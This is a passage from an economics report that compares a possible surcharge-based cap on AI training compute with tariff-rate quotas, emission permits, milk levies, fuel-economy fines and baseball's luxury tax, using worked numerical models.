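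Riker concludes that uncertainty about the market produces only a narrow range of effects. With a quota of 300 million kilograms and an extra tariff of 20 per cent, imports fall by between 22.45 per cent (10th percentile) and 22.52 per cent (90th percentile).

The published range for imports looks far too narrow. In Riker's data, the average import price rose by about 2 per cent in 2016 and fell by about 0.8 per cent in 2017. With his elasticity, price changes that varied this much would make imports about 4 per cent higher or lower at the same percentiles. The published range is roughly a hundredth as wide. It matches the uncertainty about the average of 10,000 draws, which is much smaller than the variation between draws. With the wider range, importers would fill the quota of 400 million kilograms in roughly one year in seven and fail to fill the quota of 375 million in about one year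 in six. Even these figures are rough, since they rest on only two annual price changes.

Uncertainty would matter much more for compute. The largest quota in the table, 400 million kilograms, is only a third bigger than the smallest, 300 million, yet that range covers every outcome from a quota that importers exceed to one they don't fill. If a developer's compute use grew fourfold a year, it would grow by a third in about eleven weeks. An allowance that was more than the developer needed in January could be well below what it wanted by the summer.

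Neither this model nor Hallren and Riker's includes a few large importers that watch one another's purchases, as AI developers do. (Riker mentions a 2010 model by the economist Margherita Scoppola that does include such rivals, with limits on their capacity.) The two models' results are therefore more useful for understanding the price schedule than for predicting what developers in a race would do.

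### Manufacturers that depend on imported materials

A textile mill that buys cotton resembles an AI developer more closely than a beef importer does, because the mill uses the restricted good to make something else. China charges a tariff of 1 per cent on cotton imports within its quota and 40 per cent on imports above it. Importers filled the quota, and Chinese cotton still cost far more than cotton on the world market, so mills in China had good reason to look for alternatives.

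Firms that used imported cotton could have bought more domestic cotton, switched to synthetic fibres, wasted less or moved production abroad. Sweet manufacturers facing the American sugar quota have similar options. Fill rates and price gaps indicate how strong the incentive was, but researchers would need records of firms' purchases and investment to find out which option they chose.

In Hallren and Riker's first model, a tariff of 20 per cent above the quota reduces the restricted imports by 13.4 units, or 45 per cent. Buyers replace about 10 of those units with domestic goods and imports from elsewhere, so total purchases fall by only about 3 per cent. A regulator that looked only at the restricted imports might greatly overestimate the policy's effect.

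The same could happen with a compute cap if developers moved work abroad or relabelled it as inference.

### Counting compute without a border

Customs officials have a simpler task than a compute regulator would. Goods arrive at a known place and time, and officials can weigh and inspect them. In the European beef trade, a shipment counts towards the quota only after it reaches the port, and the authorities report it almost immediately. They can also hold the goods until the importer pays the tariff.

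A training run takes place inside a data centre, and most of the records belong to the developer. By the time a regulator has checked how much compute the run used, the developer may already have the model. A regulator could come closer to a customs officer's position by requiring developers to pay or leave a deposit before any run that might exceed their allowance.

Goods are also easier to classify than computing. Customs officials can tell beef from butter by looking at it, but the same chips can run both experiments and customer services on the same day. Even with goods, firms choose the cheapest category open to them. European customs rules let importers bring in identical boneless beef under either the licensed quota or the free one, and Hezarkhani and colleagues report that licence holders used the free one whenever they could. If a compute cap had separate allowances for experiments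 and final training runs, developers would probably assign each job to whichever allowance had more room.

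## What firms did when they could pay to exceed other limits

Governments and sports leagues have also charged for exceeding limits on carbon emissions, milk production, cars' fuel consumption and players' pay. Unlike most tariff-rate quotas, these limits are meant to hold something down, so they are closer to a compute cap. Baseball teams are probably the most similar to AI developers, because what a team gains from its spending depends on how much its rivals spend.

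### Emission permits in California and New Zealand

California limits greenhouse gas emissions from almost everything except farming. Emitters must hand in a permit for each tonne they emit, and they can trade permits or save them for later. For 2013 to 2020 the state created about 2,509 million permits. It auctioned permits at a minimum price of $10.50 in 2013, and kept 122 million in a reserve to sell at $40, $45 and $50 if the market price rose that far. All these prices rose each year by 5 per cent plus inflation. This was close to the mix of limit and price that Roberts and Spence had suggested, except that the reserve could run out.

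In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019) found that the permit price was very unlikely to settle between the minimum and the reserve prices, at whatever level would bring emissions down to the cap. They simulated 1,000 combinations of emissions and emission cuts, using only information from before the market opened. The table gives the probabilities for the actual cap, for the cap that would have made a price in between most likely, and for a likely version of the state's extension to 2030, which has a firm price ceiling.

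| Where the permit price ends up | Actual cap, 2013–2020 | Cap of 2,416 million tonnes | Extension to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or near the minimum | 95.1% | 50% | 46% |
| Between the minimum and the reserve prices (or ceiling) | 0.9% | 8.1% | 20% |
| At the reserve prices (or ceiling) | 2.9% | 26.5% | 34% |
| Above the reserve prices | 1.1% | 15.4% | – |

Borenstein and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that emissions are hard to predict, because they depend on the economy and the weather. The forecast for 2015 ranged from 316 to 390 million tonnes. The second is that emitters respond little to the permit price. The researchers estimate that raising it from the minimum to the top of the reserve range would cut emissions by only about 35 million tonnes over all eight years, or 1.4 per cent of the cap. Burning 114 gallons of petrol releases about a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a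 permit price of $50 adds only about 44 cents a gallon. California also had separate rules on vehicles and renewable electricity, which forced many of the possible cuts regardless of the permit price.

In the 21 auctions held through 2017, the price averaged 67 cents above the minimum, and some permits went unsold in five of them. Emissions stayed below the cap, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the price of exceeding it.

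A surcharge could raise the price of compute by a much larger proportion than 44 cents raises the price of a gallon of petrol, so developers would probably respond more than California's drivers did. But their demand is much harder to predict. With a surcharge of 3, the firm in the worked example uses exactly its allowance of 25 units if it would otherwise use between 25 and 100. If its unconstrained use grew fourfold a year, it would go from 25 to 100 units in twelve months. The cap would have no effect before those twelve months, and the firm would pay to exceed it afterwards.

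New Zealand has had trouble with a limited reserve. Its scheme originally let emitters pay the government a fixed price per tonne instead of handing in permits, which put a firm ceiling on permit prices. The government later replaced this with a reserve of permits that it releases when the auction price reaches a trigger, which Bell Gully's *NZ ETS cost containment reserve trigger price set to rise materially* (2021) describes as essentially a price cap for the auctions. At the December 2022 auction, however, the reserve had no permits to sell, and the price reached NZ$79, above the NZ$70 trigger, according to NZX and EEX (2022), the exchanges that run the auctions.

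A year later the reserve held 8 million permits, but the government had raised the trigger prices to NZ$173 and NZ$216 while permits traded at about NZ$76. The Ministry for the Environment's *NZ ETS interim auction monitor report 06 December 2023* (2023) reports that no auction that year sold any permits. By December 2025 the market price had fallen to NZ$41.70, and NZX and EEX (2025) recorded no bidders.

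Emitters had less need to buy because they had saved permits from earlier years. New Zealand's Climate Change Commission put the surplus at 33 to 66 million permits in 2023, according to the McGuinness Institute's *2023 update to the New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme* (2025). The cap for all of 2024 was 27.9 million tonnes. Similarly, if a compute scheme let developers save unused allowance, a developer could build up several years' worth while the cap was slack, then use it all on one very large training run without paying any surcharge.

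### The European milk levy

From 1984 to 2015, the European Union limited how much milk farmers in each member state could sell. In the quota's last years, the levy for exceeding it was €27.83 per 100 kilograms, or about €278 a tonne. The table gives the European Commission's figures for deliveries to dairies, as published in FDBusiness' *Six EU Member States Exceed Their Milk Quota*, EU Reporter's *Five member states exceeded 2012/13 milk quota (for deliveries)* (2013), WiredGov's *Eight Member States exceeded their 2013/14 milk quota* (2014) and The Cattle Site's *Last EU Milk Quotas Exceeded by Over Two Million Tonnes* (2015).

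| Year to 31 March | Countries over quota | Total excess (tonnes) | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 | 283,000 | €79 million |
| 2013 | 5 | 163,700 | €46 million |
| 2014 | 8 | 1,469,000 | €409 million |
| 2015 | 12 | 2,938,000 | €818 million |

The excess was small, at 1 per cent of all milk produced in 2013/14 and about 2 per cent the year after. The Andersons Centre's *Superlevy* (2015) reports that Poland had the largest overshoot in the last year, at 5.8 per cent, and that Germany had the largest bill, €309 million for an overshoot of 3.7 per cent.

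The EU as a whole was 6 per cent below its total quota in 2012/13 and 2.1 per cent below in 2014/15. This is weak evidence that the levy worked, because in many countries farmers didn't want to produce as much as the quota allowed. Bulgaria was 54 per cent below its quota in the last year, and Britain was 1.6 billion litres below in 2013/14, according to the Rural Payments Agency's *Milk production stays within UK's quota*. Countries where the quota did limit production provide better evidence. None exceeded it by more than 6 per cent in the last year, although it is unclear how much more their farmers would have produced without the levy.

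Many farmers also faced a lower price than the official rate. Each had an individual quota, but FarmingUK explains that the levy was due only if the country exceeded its national quota, and farmers then shared the bill in proportion to their contribution. Suppose some farmers exceed their quotas by 20 tonnes in total and others leave 15 tonnes unused. The country is 5 tonnes over, so it owes about €1,390. If the farmers who exceeded their quotas split that bill, each excess tonne costs them about €70 instead of €278. If the others had left 20 tonnes unused, the excess would have cost nothing. A government that pooled developers' allowances would weaken its surcharge in the same way, because a developer could exceed its share cheaply whenever others used less than theirs.

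The levy per tonne stayed the same over these four years, but the excess in 2014/15 was 18 times that in 2012/13. A likely reason is that farmers knew the quota would end on 31 March 2015. Farmers who wanted larger herds after that date had to start building them earlier, and the extra cows produced milk while the levy still applied. Better milk prices may also have contributed. Ireland's agriculture minister told parliament that he and several colleagues had asked the Commission to ease the levy in its final year, but the member states could not agree (Oireachtas, 2014).

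A compute cap with a known end date could likewise become less effective as that date approached. Developers would want to be ready when it ended, and they would have to pay the surcharge for their head start only until then.

### Fines for missing fuel-economy standards

American law sets a minimum average fuel economy for the new vehicles that each carmaker sells. In the late 1990s the standard was 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 20.7 for light trucks. A carmaker that fell short owed $50 for every vehicle in its fleet for each mile per gallon of shortfall. It could avoid the fine by using credits earned in years when it beat the standard, or by making up the shortfall within three years.

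Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, found that carmakers responded in three ways.

| Response | Largest makers in the group | Average gap from the car standard, 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the standard | Toyota, Honda | Honda: 3.96 miles per gallon above |
| Just met it | Ford, General Motors, Chrysler | Less than 0.2 above |
| Missed it and paid | BMW, Mercedes | Mercedes: 3.29 below |

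These groups of carmakers match the three cases in the price schedule for compute. The fine was $50 a car for each mile per gallon below the standard, so Mercedes paid an average of about $165 a car, which is very little on a luxury car. BMW and Mercedes missed the standard every year from 1987 and paid about $500 million between them. The regulator's *Summary of CAFE Fines Collected* (NHTSA, 2012) lists $819 million in fines for model years up to 2010, nearly all of it paid by European brands. It lists no fines for Ford or General Motors.

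The American makers' behaviour is harder to explain. Jacobsen estimates that raising the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost them several hundred dollars per vehicle, far more than the $50 fine. If they had cared only about the fine, they would have paid it. His model therefore includes a fixed cost of breaking the rule at all, which covers lawsuits, damage to the company's image and lost political influence. A maker misses the standard only if its extra profit exceeds the fine plus this cost. Jacobsen can't measure the cost directly, but he infers that it was large for the American makers and small for the European ones.

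H may be smaller than these figures suggest. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, put the cost of a one-mile-per-gallon increase at $9 to $27 per vehicle. They studied a bonus that makers received for vehicles able to run on alternative fuel. A maker minimising its costs should use this bonus until doing so costs as much as a real improvement in fuel economy, so the cost of using the bonus reveals the cost of the improvement. On this estimate, the American makers complied because it was cheaper than the fine. Jacobsen attributes part of the difference to petrol prices. His data come from years when petrol cost about $1.45 a gallon and buyers wanted large vehicles. At $3.50 a gallon, the cost in his model falls to zero for Ford's cars and by more than half for most other fleets.

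The late 1990s are more relevant to a compute cap because the standard then required makers to give up something their customers wanted. If Jacobsen is right, some firms obeyed a limit that they could profitably have paid to exceed, unlike the parents in the day-care experiment. An AI developer that depends on government contracts or public trust might also stay within its allowance for such reasons. But a developer with less to lose would pay, and it could gain from the others' restraint. When American makers sold fewer large, powerful vehicles to meet the standard, makers that paid fines or already had better fuel economy than the standard required sold more of them. Citing Jacobsen, the Mackinac Center reports that European makers' profits would rise by 2.0 per cent in the first year after a one-mile-per-gallon increase in the standard.

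The standard doesn't limit total fuel use, because a maker can sell as many vehicles as it likes if their average fuel economy is high enough. In Jacobsen's simulation, raising the standard by one mile per gallon reduces petrol consumption by 0.8 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in the long run, as new cars replace old ones. A petrol tax that saved the same amount of fuel would cost society between a sixth and a third as much, partly because it also gives people a reason to drive less.

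More carmakers paid fines as the standards became stricter. In 2023, General Motors paid its first fine in the programme's 40-year history. The regulator noted that the company had planned to use credits but decided to pay instead, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Chrysler's parent company paid $190 million in the first half of 2024 for model years 2019 and 2020, according to Transport Topics' *Stellantis Forks Out $190 Million in US Fuel Economy Fines* (2024). By then the fine had risen to $17 for each tenth of a mile per gallon, more than three times the rate in Jacobsen's data. Fines for model years 2011 to 2020 totalled more than $1.1 billion, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*.

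In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the fuel economy standard to zero. The regulator then told carmakers that they would owe no fines from model year 2022 onward, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). A carmaker that had spent money to meet the 2022 standard could have missed it without paying a fine.

Developers might discount a compute surcharge if they thought a later government would cancel it. A surcharge of 3 with an even chance of cancellation deters a developer no more than a guaranteed surcharge of 1.5, so the government would have to set it at 6 to get the effect of a guaranteed 3. Stellantis's fines came due four or five years after the model years they covered, which left time for the law to change. Developers would have much less reason to expect cancellation if they had to pay before a training run began.

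### Baseball's luxury tax

Since 2003, Major League Baseball teams have paid a tax on the part of their payroll above a threshold, which was $244 million in 2026. The rate depends on how far a team exceeds the threshold and for how many years in a row. In 2023 the Philadelphia Phillies, over the threshold for a second year, owed 30 per cent on the first $20 million of excess and 42 per cent on the next part, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Repeat payers in 2025 owed 110 per cent on every dollar above $301 million, according to CBS Sports' *Dodgers rack up record-smashing $169 million luxury tax bill*. At that rate, each further dollar of salary costs a team $2.10.

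The richest baseball teams pay the luxury tax. The Los Angeles Dodgers had a payroll of $417 million in 2025 and owed another $169 million in tax, about $128 million of it at the top rate. Eight teams owed a total of $210 million for 2023, according to ABC News' *World Series champion Dodgers top MLB luxury tax at $103 million*, and nine owed $311 million for 2024. theScore's *Dodgers to pay record $169M luxury tax* puts the total for 2025 at $403 million. Clubs think the tax has had little or no effect on the Dodgers and the New York Mets in recent years, according to Fox Sports' *MLB Owners Propose Hard Salary Cap and Floor* (2026).

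Some other teams stay just below the threshold. The Chicago Cubs began the 2026 season $25,000 below it and Detroit $2.5 million below, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *The Dodgers shattered MLB's spending record at $515 million in 2025*. League-wide payroll has grown 149 per cent since 2003, while revenue has grown 247 per cent, on the league's figures. The tax may have contributed to this gap, but so may changes in how teams value and pay players.

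The earlier racing model, in which each side's reward depends on its share of the total, helps explain why a tax on the leader has mixed effects. Suppose winning is worth 400 to a rich team and 100 to a poor one, because the rich team has more fans and a larger television audience. Talent costs 1 per unit, and each team adds talent until the gain from another unit equals what that unit costs, including any tax. If the rich team has x units and the poor team y, that gain is 400·y/(x + y)² for the rich team and 100·x/(x + y)² for the poor team. The table shows the result with no limit, with a 100 per cent tax on talent above 30 units, and with a hard cap of 30.

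| Rule | Rich team's talent | Poor team's talent | Total | Rich team's chance of winning | Rich team's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80% | 256 |
| Tax above 30 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 67% | 208 |
| Hard cap of 30 | 30 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 55% | 189 |

The tax reduces the rich team's spending by about 20 units, but the poor team spends 6 more because it now has a better chance of winning. A regulator that watched only the leading AI developer would similarly overestimate how much a surcharge slowed the whole field. To keep the rich team at 30 units, each unit above the limit would have to cost at least 3.3 times the ordinary price, but baseball's top tax rate raises the cost to only 2.1 times.

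In the earlier example of a race between equal rivals, both preferred an effective hard cap to the surcharge. Here the rich team would rather pay the tax, because the part of its lead it would lose under a hard cap is worth more to it than the tax. A leading AI developer might lobby for a soft cap for the same reason, while the developers behind it might want a hard one.

Baseball's owners now want a hard cap. Their November 2026 proposal would limit payrolls to $258.2 million from 2028 and require teams to spend at least $180.2 million. Eight teams would have to cut a combined $528 million from their payrolls, according to Fox Sports' *MLB Proposes Delaying Salary Cap Start Until 2028 In Talks With Players* (2026). The players' union agreed to the luxury tax in 2003 but says it will never accept a cap, and the owners announced a lockout on 1 December 2026. The league says a cap would give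 small-market teams a fairer chance. Scott Boras, the sport's leading agent, says in CityNews' *MLB says it is locking out players* (2026) that the owners want to keep their costs fixed and make their teams more valuable.

Spending also leads to success less reliably in baseball than in AI. The Dodgers won the championship in 2024 and 2025, but the Mets finished fourth in their division in 2023 despite a record tax bill. CBS Sports' *MLB's biggest issues to be solved in the new CBA* points out that the 2026 champions, Milwaukee, had a payroll below the owners' proposed minimum. Since more compute generally produces a better model, a developer may be willing to pay a higher multiple than the Dodgers do.

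### Rising rates and a duty to make up the excess

A uniform surcharge restrains the firms that gain least from exceeding the limit, while the others pay and exceed it. Charging more for repeated excess is one way to restrain the firms that pay. Baseball does this with its tax on payrolls above a threshold, but a team that finishes a year below the threshold returns to the lower rates. The Toronto Blue Jays started 2024 with a projected payroll of $244.3 million, then traded players during the season and finished at $233.9 million, below the $237 million threshold. This saved them about $21 million in tax when they exceeded the threshold again in 2025. They opened 2026 with a payroll of $319.5 million.

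The higher rates changed Toronto's behaviour, but only for one season. The Dodgers, Mets, New York Yankees and Phillies paid in all four years from 2022 to 2025. If a compute surcharge rose in the same way and a single year under the cap reset it, a developer could spend that year on smaller experiments and postpone its large runs to the next. Basing the rate on a developer's total excess over the past several years would prevent this. The rate would also have to rise as demand grew.

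In the European Union's emissions market, a company that emits more than its permits cover must pay a penalty and also hand in the missing permits the following year. The market's 2003 directive set the penalty at €100 for each excess tonne from 2008. Paying it gives the company more time but doesn't let it emit more overall.

Carmakers selling in the United States could either make up a shortfall against the fuel-economy standard or pay a fine for it. Ford fell below the standard in some years and exceeded it in others, and its credits and debts almost exactly cancelled out. BMW and Mercedes paid the fine, which cleared their shortfall, and fell short again the next year. If they had still owed the shortfall after paying the fine, they would eventually have had to sell more efficient cars, pay a rapidly growing amount to clear the debt, or leave the market.

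Requiring a developer to make up its excess the following year can deter it even without a surcharge. Suppose the firm in the worked example uses 35 units this year against an allowance of 25, so it can use only 15 next year. The ten extra units are worth about 34 to it now, and the ten it gives up next year are worth about 51, because it has to drop more valuable work. If its demand has grown fourfold by then, the loss is about 204. The faster demand grows, the more the firm loses by borrowing from next year's allowance.

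This assumes that the developer will still care about next year's allowance. It may not if it expects one large run to put it permanently ahead of its rivals, or if it expects the government to forgive the debt, as Congress forgave the carmakers' fines. The duty is also of little use if a single run can cause a catastrophe, because using less compute the following year wouldn't undo it.

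## Whether capacity bought in advance commits a firm

A firm can influence its rivals by buying capacity before they settle their own plans. In the races described so far, the two sides chose their spending at the same time, so neither could do this. Early purchases matter under a soft cap because the surcharge makes later expansion expensive. If rivals can see how much capacity a firm has, and know that it would pay extra for more, they can predict roughly how much it will sell. The surcharge may then change prices and quantities even if no firm pays it.

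### How early purchases change what rivals do

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm might build more capacity than it needed, so that it could flood the market if a competitor appeared. Avinash Dixit questioned in 1980 whether the competitor should believe this threat, because once the competitor has entered, the established firm will do whatever is then most profitable, which may be to leave the spare capacity idle. In Dixit's model, the established firm therefore builds only what it would use after entry.

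Capacity can still deter a competitor because the firm has already paid for it. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 3 to build and 1 to run. Before building, the firm expands only if another unit of output brings in more than 4. Once the capacity is built, the firm will produce that unit for anything above 1, so a competitor that sees the finished plant should expect tougher competition.

Early purchases can also make firms hold back. Economists have two standard models of competition between a few firms. In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and sells as much as customers want at that price. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to sell, and prices settle at the level where customers buy that much. Cournot competition leads to higher prices because a firm that expands expects its rival to cut prices rather than lose sales, so it expects to win fewer customers.

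David Kreps and José Scheinkman connected the two models in 1983. In their model, two firms with identical products first build capacity, which they cannot exceed, and then set prices. Without a limit on capacity, they would undercut each other until the price fell to cost. The limit keeps them at the Cournot price, because a firm already selling all it can make gains nothing by charging less.

Their limit is rigid, like a hard cap. *Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition* (Maggi, 1996) lets firms exceed their capacity, and finds that the outcome moves from Bertrand to Cournot as capacity constraints become more important. *Endogenous Mode of Competition in General Equilibrium* (Neary and Tharakan, 2005) explains why. A firm that buys capacity commits itself to paying a penalty if it later produces more than that capacity, and a larger penalty makes the commitment stronger.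 The capacity can influence rivals only if they see it before they set their prices. The firm has a reason to buy in advance only if a unit of capacity costs less than the penalty it avoids.

### Two importers that buy licences and then set prices

*Tariffication of Tariff Rate Quotas under oligopolistic competition* (Scoppola, 2008) applies Maggi's idea to tariff-rate quotas, with the tariff above the quota as the penalty. Two large firms import competing brands of the same good. Each unit costs c to bring to market before tariffs, and the tariff is t within the quota and T above it. The model has four steps.

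1. The government gives out free licences to import at the lower tariff, according to past imports. The two large firms receive some, and many small importers receive the rest.
2. The small importers have higher costs, so they sell licences to the large firms. The licence price, L, rises as the large firms buy more.
3. Each large firm sees how many licences the other holds, and both set their prices.
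4. A firm that sells more than its licences cover pays T on the excess.

The firms pay for their licences before they set prices. Another unit then costs a firm c + t while it has licences left and c + T once it has run out. This is the kinked price schedule of a soft cap, except that each firm can move the kink by buying licences. The outcome depends on how T compares with a critical value T* and with L + t, the cost of a licence plus the lower tariff.

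- If T equals L + t, importing late costs no more than buying a licence early. Licences commit the firms to nothing, and they charge the Bertrand price.
- If T lies between L + t and T*, the firms charge what they would in Bertrand competition if every unit cost c + T. They do so even if they have a licence for every unit they import.
- If T is above T*, they charge the Cournot price, and raising T further changes nothing.

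A numerical example shows how a tariff that nobody pays can affect prices. Suppose the first firm sells

q1 = 10 − p1 + 0.5·p2

and the second firm's sales follow the mirror image of this equation. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses one unit of sales, and its rival gains half a unit. Importing a unit with a licence costs 2, including the licence, however many the firms buy.

In Bertrand competition, the first firm takes its rival's price p2 as given and maximises (p1 − 2)·q1 by setting p1 = (12 + 0.5·p2)/2. The second firm faces the same problem, so both charge 8 and sell 6 units. If the unit cost were C instead of 2, each would charge (10 + C)/1.5.

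For Cournot competition, the two demand equations have to be turned round so that prices depend on quantities:

p1 = 20 − (4/3)·q1 − (2/3)·q2

Each firm now chooses its most profitable quantity, given its rival's quantity. Both sell 5.4 units at a price of 9.2. Bertrand competition would lead to the same price if each unit cost 3.8, because (10 + 3.8)/1.5 is 9.2. The critical cost of importing without a licence is therefore 3.8.

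| Cost of a unit without a licence | Price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 36 | Bertrand |
| 3 | 8.67 | 5.67 | 37.8 | In between |
| 3.8 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 38.9 | Cournot |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 38.9 | Cournot |

In the last three rows, the firms buy a licence for every unit, so each unit costs them 2. Yet the price is 8 per cent higher when a unit without a licence would cost 3 than when it would cost 2.

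Suppose that each firm buys licences for 5.4 units and charges 9.2 per unit, and that each unit beyond its licences costs it an extra 3. Either firm can cut its price to 8.8 and sell 5.8 units. It pays 3 per unit for the additional 0.4, and its profit rises from 38.88 to 39.04. Neither firm can therefore convince the other that it will sell only 5.4 units. If each firm instead had licences for 5.67 units and charged 8.67, a price cut would no longer raise either firm's profit.

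When extra units cost 3.8, cutting the price from 9.2 isn't profitable either, so both firms can stop at 5.4. A higher cost for extra units would let them commit to selling less, but each would then gain by buying more licences at the ordinary cost of 2, so they stay at 5.4.

The penalty needed to reach the Cournot outcome depends on how closely the products compete. Neary and Tharakan's price formulas imply a critical surcharge of

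s* = e²·(a − m) / (2 + e)

where m is the cost of a unit with a licence, a is the price at which the first unit would sell if the rival sold nothing, and e runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. In the example, a is 20 and e is 0.5, so s* is 1.8. If e were 0.9, s* would be about 5. Firms with similar products gain more by undercutting each other, so only a larger penalty stops them.

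### The European banana quota

Until 2006, the European Union applied a tariff-rate quota to bananas from Latin America. Importers paid €75 a tonne within the quota and €680 above it, and almost nobody paid the higher rate. Chiquita and Dole accounted for more than half of EU banana imports. The EU then replaced the quota with a flat tariff of €176, and exporting countries complained to the WTO that this was too high. Both sides wanted to know which flat tariff would have left imports unchanged.

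Scoppola estimated the critical tariff for the two companies by fitting her model to Chiquita's 2005 figures and assuming that Dole was identical. Her estimates ranged from $317 to $394 a tonne, depending on how the licences were distributed and how different the brands seemed to customers. The tariff on imports above the quota was about $846 a tonne, so in her model the companies were in Cournot competition.

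A flat tariff removes the licences and the commitment they create, so the companies compete harder. Keeping their imports unchanged would therefore have required the critical tariff, but the EU chose a lower one of about $221. In the model, this tariff lowers the companies' price by 2.7 to 4.9 per cent and raises their imports by 4.4 to 7.8 per cent.

Commitment has a surprisingly small effect on these results. A licence cost $150 and the lower tariff was $93. A large company also drove up the price of licences by buying more of them, which in the model adds $67 to $124 to the cost of the last licence. These three amounts total $310 to $367 a tonne. The critical tariff is only $7 to $27 higher, so the ability to commit raises the price by less than 1 per cent.

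The effect is small because Scoppola assumed that customers saw the two brands as very different. If one company raised its price, only 10 to 17 per cent of its lost sales would go to the other, which seems low for bananas. That share could be as high as about two-thirds and the companies would still be in Cournot competition, but commitment would matter much more.

EU banana imports rose after 2006 and prices fell in some countries, as the model predicts. But the new tariff was lower than the combined $243 cost of a licence and the old tariff, so simpler models would predict the same. Scoppola also cites a 1995 study of the German market by Deodhar and Sheldon, who found that the quota led to Cournot competition among importers. This evidence is more direct because they didn't assume that importers competed this way.

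### When building capacity earns a larger allowance

The importers had an incentive to hold few licences, but firms have an incentive to build more capacity if the government bases their quotas on it. Sahay (1990), in *Trade Policy and Excess Capacity in Developing Countries*, studied import quotas that allotted materials to manufacturers according to their installed capacity. She found that such quotas can leave factories partly idle, and that replacing them with tariffs leads to full use and removes the strategic advantage the quotas give large manufacturers.

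Suppose a government divides 100 units of an imported material between two identical manufacturers in proportion to their capacity. Each unit of material is worth 4 more than it costs, and the capacity to process it costs 1. This is the gradual race from earlier, with a prize of 400 instead of 100, so each manufacturer builds 100 units of capacity. Together they can process 200 units but receive only 100. If the government had given each of them 50 units regardless of capacity, they would have built half as much and used all of it.

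In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan agreed to link chip imports to factory building in a similar way. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026) records that Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production and Taiwan would guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit. In return, a company that builds a chip plant in the United States may import a certain quantity of chips free of special American tariffs.

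Korea JoongAng Daily's *Taiwan trades U.S. investment for tariff relief, setting precedent for Korea's chipmakers* (2026) gives the example of a plant that can make 1 million wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The company could import up to 2.5 million wafers tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 million a year once the plant was running. If the 2.5 million limit is also annual, the company loses 1 million wafers of allowance when the plant opens but can make the same number there. It would have little reason to delay the opening to keep the larger allowance.

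Imports above the allowance would face a reduced tariff, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead 'democratic' high-tech supply chain with US* (2026). The arrangement is therefore a tariff-rate quota that a company can enlarge by building in the United States. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has said that companies that build nothing there would probably face a 100 per cent tariff.

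The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* cites an analyst's estimate that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, could export everything it made in Taiwan tariff-free once 40 per cent of its capacity was in the United States. The allowance would then cover the other 60 per cent, which is 1.5 times 40.

Press reports differ on what the multiple of 1.5 applies to. Korea JoongAng Daily refers to the plant's capacity, and The Decoder refers to its actual production. If the allowance depends on capacity, a company could earn it while leaving the plant partly idle, as in Sahay's case. If it depends on production, the company has to run the plant.

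Nobody has yet seen how companies respond to the full arrangement, because the tariff it offers relief from doesn't exist. As of 26 November 2026, the United States had not announced a broad tariff on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026). The 25 per cent tariff that took effect in January covers only what Okun's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes as a narrow set of advanced chips and related products, and it exempts chips for American data centres. Lutnick has talked of a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The tariffs that the government proposed in November on goods from 14 economies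 largely exclude chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

Companies are investing anyway. TSMC had committed $165 billion to American plants by the time of the agreement, and The Straits Times now puts the figure at $265 billion. *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that Taiwanese companies plan to invest another $20 billion, mainly in chips and AI servers. The threat of a tariff may have contributed. But Taiwan's deputy premier said the $250 billion was based on companies' existing expansion plans, so it is unclear how much of the investment the agreement caused.

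The United States wants more factories, so it may not mind if companies build extra ones to earn a larger allowance, but a regulator trying to restrain compute would not want developers to buy extra chips for the same reason. Developers would have that incentive if their allowances depended on how many chips they owned or how much compute they had recently used, as under Bornstein and Bedi's permit rule. They would also have those chips ready if the government later relaxed the cap. The regulator could remove the incentive by basing allowances on compute used before it announced the scheme, although that would favour established developers.

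### Why training compute is different

In these economic models, capacity limits how much a firm can sell. Training compute doesn't, because once a developer has trained an AI model, it can serve as many customers as its inference chips allow. A small training allowance therefore limits how good the developer's next model can be, but doesn't stop the developer from cutting its price and taking customers from a rival. A limit on inference, or on all compute, would be much more like the importers' licences.

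When firms compete on quality, a penalty for late expansion may have no effect. In the gradual race described earlier, two developers share a prize of 100 in proportion to their compute, and each uses 25 units at a price of 1. Suppose they can buy any amount in advance at that price but must pay 2 for each unit they add later. Each still uses 25 units and buys them all in advance. Neither buys fewer, because doing so would not persuade its rival to do the same.

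A surcharge restrains this race only if developers can't avoid it by buying early. Under a soft cap they can't, because the regulator fixes the allowance. Developers therefore can't choose a commitment in a first stage, as the importers do when they buy licences. The closest AI equivalent to those licences would be a scheme like the one Roberts and Spence proposed for pollution. Developers would buy permits from one another before training and pay a fee for any compute the permits didn't cover.

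Chips are also a weaker commitment than licences because developers can move them between training and inference. A rival that knows how many chips a developer owns doesn't know how many it will use for training. A legal allowance for training would be more informative, but only if the regulator published it and could detect training that the developer labelled as inference.

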